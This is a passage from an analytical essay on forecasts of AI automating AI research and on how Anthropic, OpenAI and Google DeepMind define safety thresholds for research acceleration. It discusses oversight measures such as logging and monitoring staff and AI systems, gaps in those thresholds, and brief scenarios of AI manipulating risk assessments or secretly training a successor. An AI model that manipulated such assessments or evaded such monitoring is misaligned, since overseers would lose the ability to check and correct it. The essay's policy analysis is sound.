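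As an example with invented numbers, suppose the trend reaches the top of RE-Bench in December 2026. A forecaster might add 5 months for AI to handle larger codebases, 4 months for it to work without a score and 9 months for everything else, giving June 2028. The benchmark supplies only the first date, and the other 18 months are the forecaster's judgement. A three-month error in the RE-Bench date would move the forecast by three months, but if every gap took twice as long as estimated, the forecast would move by 18 months.

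The method at least states its judgements openly. Someone who says that human parity on a benchmark means takeoff is close is in effect assuming that all the gaps are near zero.

### The revision of 10 November

The AI Futures Project later built a more detailed simulation, the AI Futures Model, in which automation speeds up research and the resulting progress allows more automation. In February 2026, Kwa published a simpler version that predicted AI would automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032, according to METR's *Notas de investigación*.

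The AI Futures Project now expects the main milestones much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their rough definition, a company with such AI would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

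The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They then use six methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive:

| Method | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" | Recent pace of progress, and a judgement of how AI's taste compares with researchers' | July or September 2027 |
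| Extend the growth in staff productivity | Employees' reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's levels of automation | Anthropic's classification of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gain from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Benchmark scores, with employees' reports or an assumption about past automation | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | An assumption that software progress alone can keep accelerating | Sometime in 2027 |
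| AI Futures Model, limited to simulations that match METR's estimate | METR's assessment and the model's other assumptions | February 2027 |

Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, is one of the abilities that benchmarks test least. None of the methods starts from human parity on a discovery benchmark. Scores mostly affect the forecasts through the capabilities index, which helps show how fast models are improving. The forecasts rely on the judgements for the level AI has reached and how much it helps researchers.

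The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than agreement between six independent forecasts would be, because several rely on Anthropic's data or on what its employees report. An error there would affect more than one forecast. Four of the methods also leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late if the feedback loop is strong.

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from filtering the AI Futures Model's simulated futures. Lifland and colleagues kept only those in which AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, less than 4% of the simulations had predicted a speed-up that large. Filtering makes sense if the model is right and reality is one of its unlikely cases, but if the model is wrong, the remaining simulations may match November by accident and predict February poorly. Lifland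 and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later.

### Cotra's extrapolation

On 6 November, Cotra concluded from the same assessment that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Cotra had estimated that AI was making Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as productive, and expects further progress in AI to speed them up more.

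A simple calculation (not Cotra's) shows how compounding can produce such a date. Suppose AI now advances at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles each time it makes what used to be a year of progress. The next "year" of progress takes 6 months, the one after that 3, then 1.5, and so on, so the whole infinite series fits into 12 months. But if each "year" of progress raises the pace by only 20%, the first two take 6 and 5 months, and after 12 months AI has made just over two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

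Both versions start from METR's estimate of a doubling and differ only in how much each step of progress adds to the next, which is the quantity with the least data behind it. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and the tenfold uplift very uncertain. The extrapolation is best read as what would happen if the feedback loop were strong, and METR's assessment does not show that it is.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

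In 2025, forecasters who expected very fast progress were mostly too optimistic. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that METR's 50% time horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours. Commenters in tdo's thread noted that models scored about 75% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench that month, while AI 2027 had forecast 85%. They also pointed out that one AI 2027 projection had the 80% time horizon reaching 4 hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Kokotajlo and Larsen's forecasts for RE-Bench in 2025 were also too high.

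In 2026 the errors were instead underestimates. On 14 January, when the record 50% horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra predicted that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by 5 March Cotra had raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. Around the same time, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, arguing that developers could not keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning once it made up a large share of their computing. METR's November figure for growth is still about tenfold a year, although a rate based on many models would take time to reflect a slowdown.

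| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
| Cotra (January 2026) | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February |
| *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (early 2026) | Slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | Still about tenfold a year in November |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings (August 2026) | Less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | About 1.7-fold, by the group's estimate |

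Nobody has directly tested Cotra's revised forecast, because METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure a horizon of 100 hours. Naam's benchmark-based estimate for September, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, suggests that the forecast may be right. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon, and the same ratio would put the September 50% horizon at nearly 150 hours. This figure has the same weakness as Naam's other comparisons, because it comes from converting an index score instead of timing people on long tasks.

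AI 2027's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high, but Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is now speeding up research about five months ahead of the scenario. So models could score below a forecast on tests while being more useful to researchers than the forecasters expected. But the size of that speed-up is an estimate, unlike the SWE-bench score. If the low end of METR's range is right, Anthropic's overall pace is only 1.3 times the old one, AI's contribution is smaller still, and the August model may have been closer to the truth than the forecast that replaced it.

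## Benchmarks as company safety thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that lists levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, including levels for doing AI research or speeding it up. Benchmarks used to be a convenient way to show that a model was well below those levels. Models now pass many of the tests, and Anthropic has turned first to a staff survey and then to measurements of its own progress.

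### What a low score can rule out

In a safety policy, a benchmark is most useful for ruling out a danger. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic calls this a prerequisite for original research, so a model that fails is unlikely to replace a researcher. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Passing does not establish whether a model can do original research, so the benchmark no longer helps show that a model is safe.

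Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the levels the company considers critical, in case a model improves before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for AI research, despite its RE-Bench score.

If the closer examination shows that a model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, Google may adjust the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be easier than the work it represents. But a company that raised the threshold every time a model reached it would never act on a warning, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from a justified adjustment. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes the whole policy for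 relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, the company had to argue that each model was far enough below the threshold. This allowed Anthropic to use better evidence as it emerged, but also to decide for itself how much was enough.

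### The current thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets two levels, High and Critical. In May 2026, the company said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic sets its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it last revised in July.

| Company | Threshold for AI research | What it triggers |
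|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first test | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Logging and monitoring of AI development, security research, alignment tests and reports on risk |
| Anthropic, second test | AI progress at "double the rate", plausibly because of automation and likely to speed up further | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has caused progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and a written safety case before risky uses |
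| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can "fully automate" the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with still stronger protection against theft |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No deployment until safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Safeguards during development as well |

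None of these definitions includes a benchmark score. Companies weigh scores as evidence when deciding whether a model fits a definition, and Google may also consider how much AI is speeding up its own research. It reasons that few outsiders will work harder at AI research than Google does, so its own experience is a good guide to what the models can do.

The rates also differ. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's requires progress about five times as fast as in 2024, and Google doesn't say how much acceleration is "substantial". A company that tripled its pace could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's measured one, although it might meet OpenAI's other criterion.

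*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI has not explained how the superhuman research scientist in its other criterion would differ from current models, which already outperform people at some narrow tasks. It also points out that OpenAI never defines the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Without that definition, nobody can tell in advance what the company would have to do before it could continue.

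Reaching a threshold mostly affects how a company develops or uses a model, not whether it may build one. Google requires a safety case before it releases a model or uses it internally for high-risk work, such as automating AI research, but not before it develops the model further. Google also says the whole industry needs to adopt its strongest recommended security measures.

Anthropic previously had a stricter policy. Semafor reported that the company had promised to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research.

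Anthropic's main plan for AI that automates research is an "eyes on everything" system. The company intends to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It still promises to delay development if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. OpenAI's best public model is about as strong as Anthropic's, so that condition would be hard to meet. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safety standards.

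### Sixteen employees and a coarse question

By February 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. In a risk report that month, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found this evidence inadequate. The lowest likelihood employees could choose for the next three months was "unlikely", which the survey defined as below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

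Five of the 16 did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question, but the company counted that person among those who thought the model fell short of the threshold. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, which can bias the result even when the follow-ups are honest, because nobody checks whether people who gave reassuring answers had also misunderstood.

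Anthropic also told employees, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. In one table, it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

METR's most important objection is that AI might make progress much faster without ever replacing a whole researcher. AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. This objection would apply even to a perfect survey, because it is to Anthropic's argument that a model unable to replace researchers posed little risk of this kind.

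METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and the model's months of public use without credible signs that it was automating any dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the original report had been its only evidence. A company has no record of public use when it decides whether to release a new model, or whether to internally use one it never intends to release.

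The review was an experiment. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

### Twice the fastest earlier rate

Under the July policy, acceleration reaches the threshold when Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. The company compares its current pace both with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with its fastest sustained pace before AI was contributing much. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models, so one unusually good release does not set the standard.

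Anthropic gives the example of a company that, in a normal year, triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. To double its rate of progress, the company would have to fit two such years into one, which requires roughly an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If computing power still tripled, better algorithms would have to supply all the extra progress, which is why the policy distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

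It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling. Requiring proof would be too strict, since the acceleration could be well under way before anyone had separated the causes. Finally, it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Under the July revision, AI that only offsets a slowdown in research does not cross Anthropic's threshold. For example, research might become so hard that progress would fall to half its old rate without AI, while AI doubles it back to the old rate. Anthropic would not count this because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and here the pace may simply stay steady. But AI would be doing as much to keep research going as in a case that does cross the threshold, and people might be just as unable to follow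 the work. A company could therefore come to depend heavily on AI researchers without triggering this test. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic applied the new test in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which rated the risk from automated research as low and put the speed-up from AI at less than a doubling. METR agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

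Anthropic made its next statements in filings for its planned public share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of these filings. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 6 November, Cotra argued that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR had just estimated that the pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, which are the two main parts of the test. But METR's estimate was too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra's reading is reasonable if the company should act on the most likely figure, but less so if it needs to be confident that the pace has doubled.

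Four days later, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. This is consistent with the policy, which allows the company to "observe or expect" a doubling. But in the filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on the company's website.

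The day before, Anthropic had written in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, although the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But together they make it harder to tell which of Anthropic's other promises now apply. The company must get an outside review when a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold only through models it has yet to build, it is unclear whether a report on its current models would require that review. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

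### Early tests and late measurements

The main advantage of using a benchmark as a trigger is that a company can test a model before giving thousands of copies access to its research systems. Outside evaluators can run the same test on models from several companies without seeing confidential data on staff or computing power. A clear failure is reassuring if the evaluators gave the model suitable tools and the model was trying to succeed.

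A trigger based on test scores can also lead to action. In late 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities, after rating earlier models High. This standard is stricter than waiting for proof, because uncertainty counts against the model. Hacking is easier to test than research, though, since an agent either breaks into a system or does not. A high score on a set of small research problems leaves much more doubt about whether the agent could run a research programme.

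Measuring the rate of progress avoids that problem. If AI is making a company's models improve twice as fast, it hardly matters whether agents can write a good paper alone. The measurement would also detect the case METR described in May, in which people still direct the research but AI does nearly everything else.

But the measurement comes late. Suppose a company's models normally gain one point a month on a capabilities index, scores are uncertain by up to three points, and the pace then doubles. The models move ahead of the old trend by one point a month, so the change is hard to distinguish from error for three months. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in six months at the old pace. The real delay is longer, because the research behind each model happens before anyone can test the model.

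A measured rate also has the weaknesses of benchmarks, because METR's main public evidence for the doubling is an index built from benchmark scores. In November, Kinniment and colleagues warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic's decision to act on expected progress addresses much of the delay, but it requires outsiders to trust the company more. They can compare an index score with published results, but they can't check the company's forecasts for its future models, which are among the material METR could not disclose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in being able to continue, which gives readers a reason to want an independent check. In this case, the company's decision went against its own convenience, at least on paper, because meeting the threshold brings more duties.

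Anthropic's policy warns that by the time AI automates research, it may be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be capable of manipulating it. The August report already includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Such a review may find mistakes, but it cannot replace a human reviewer in judging whether Claude is trustworthy.

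Benchmarks and measured rates of research progress work better together. A benchmark result can prompt a company to tighten security and start tracking its pace of research before any acceleration is visible, and a measured speed-up can trigger safeguards even if agents still fail the benchmark. Requiring both before acting would be the worst arrangement, because agents could greatly accelerate the work of the people using them while still failing tests of independent research.

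### Proposals for red lines

Some researchers want limits that companies do not set for themselves. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) defines a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. It cites a statement from an international meeting of scientists in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

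That wording would forbid an agent from secretly training its successor, but it would do little about the acceleration at Anthropic, where people still approve the work. A manager could approve every training run and still be unable to follow the research that led to it. A red line meant to prevent that would have to limit the pace of progress or require people to understand more than the final decision.

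The essay on OpenAI's threshold proposes that independent bodies, not the companies, decide when a model has crossed it. It notes that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside groups had tested its biology and hacking abilities, but self-improvement was the only risk category OpenAI tracked that had no outside evaluator. The essay also calls for more concrete thresholds and for companies to commit to them in advance. A concrete threshold would be harder to reinterpret under commercial pressure, but one set in law would also be slower to correct. Anthropic has revised its definition twice since February, partly because discussion kept exposing cases it had not considered.

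Anthropic favours collective action. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company called in June for AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their successors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's October filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that it will not slow down alone. According to him, Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A shared rule would remove the disadvantage of stopping first, but each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

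In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. The researchers were split on whether red lines would help, even though 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. The sample probably overstates concern in the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers found ten of them through personal recommendations and an AI safety programme.

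Greater transparency would also make a red line easier to enforce. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. A rule that applied only when a company released a model could miss the systems that speed up research the most.
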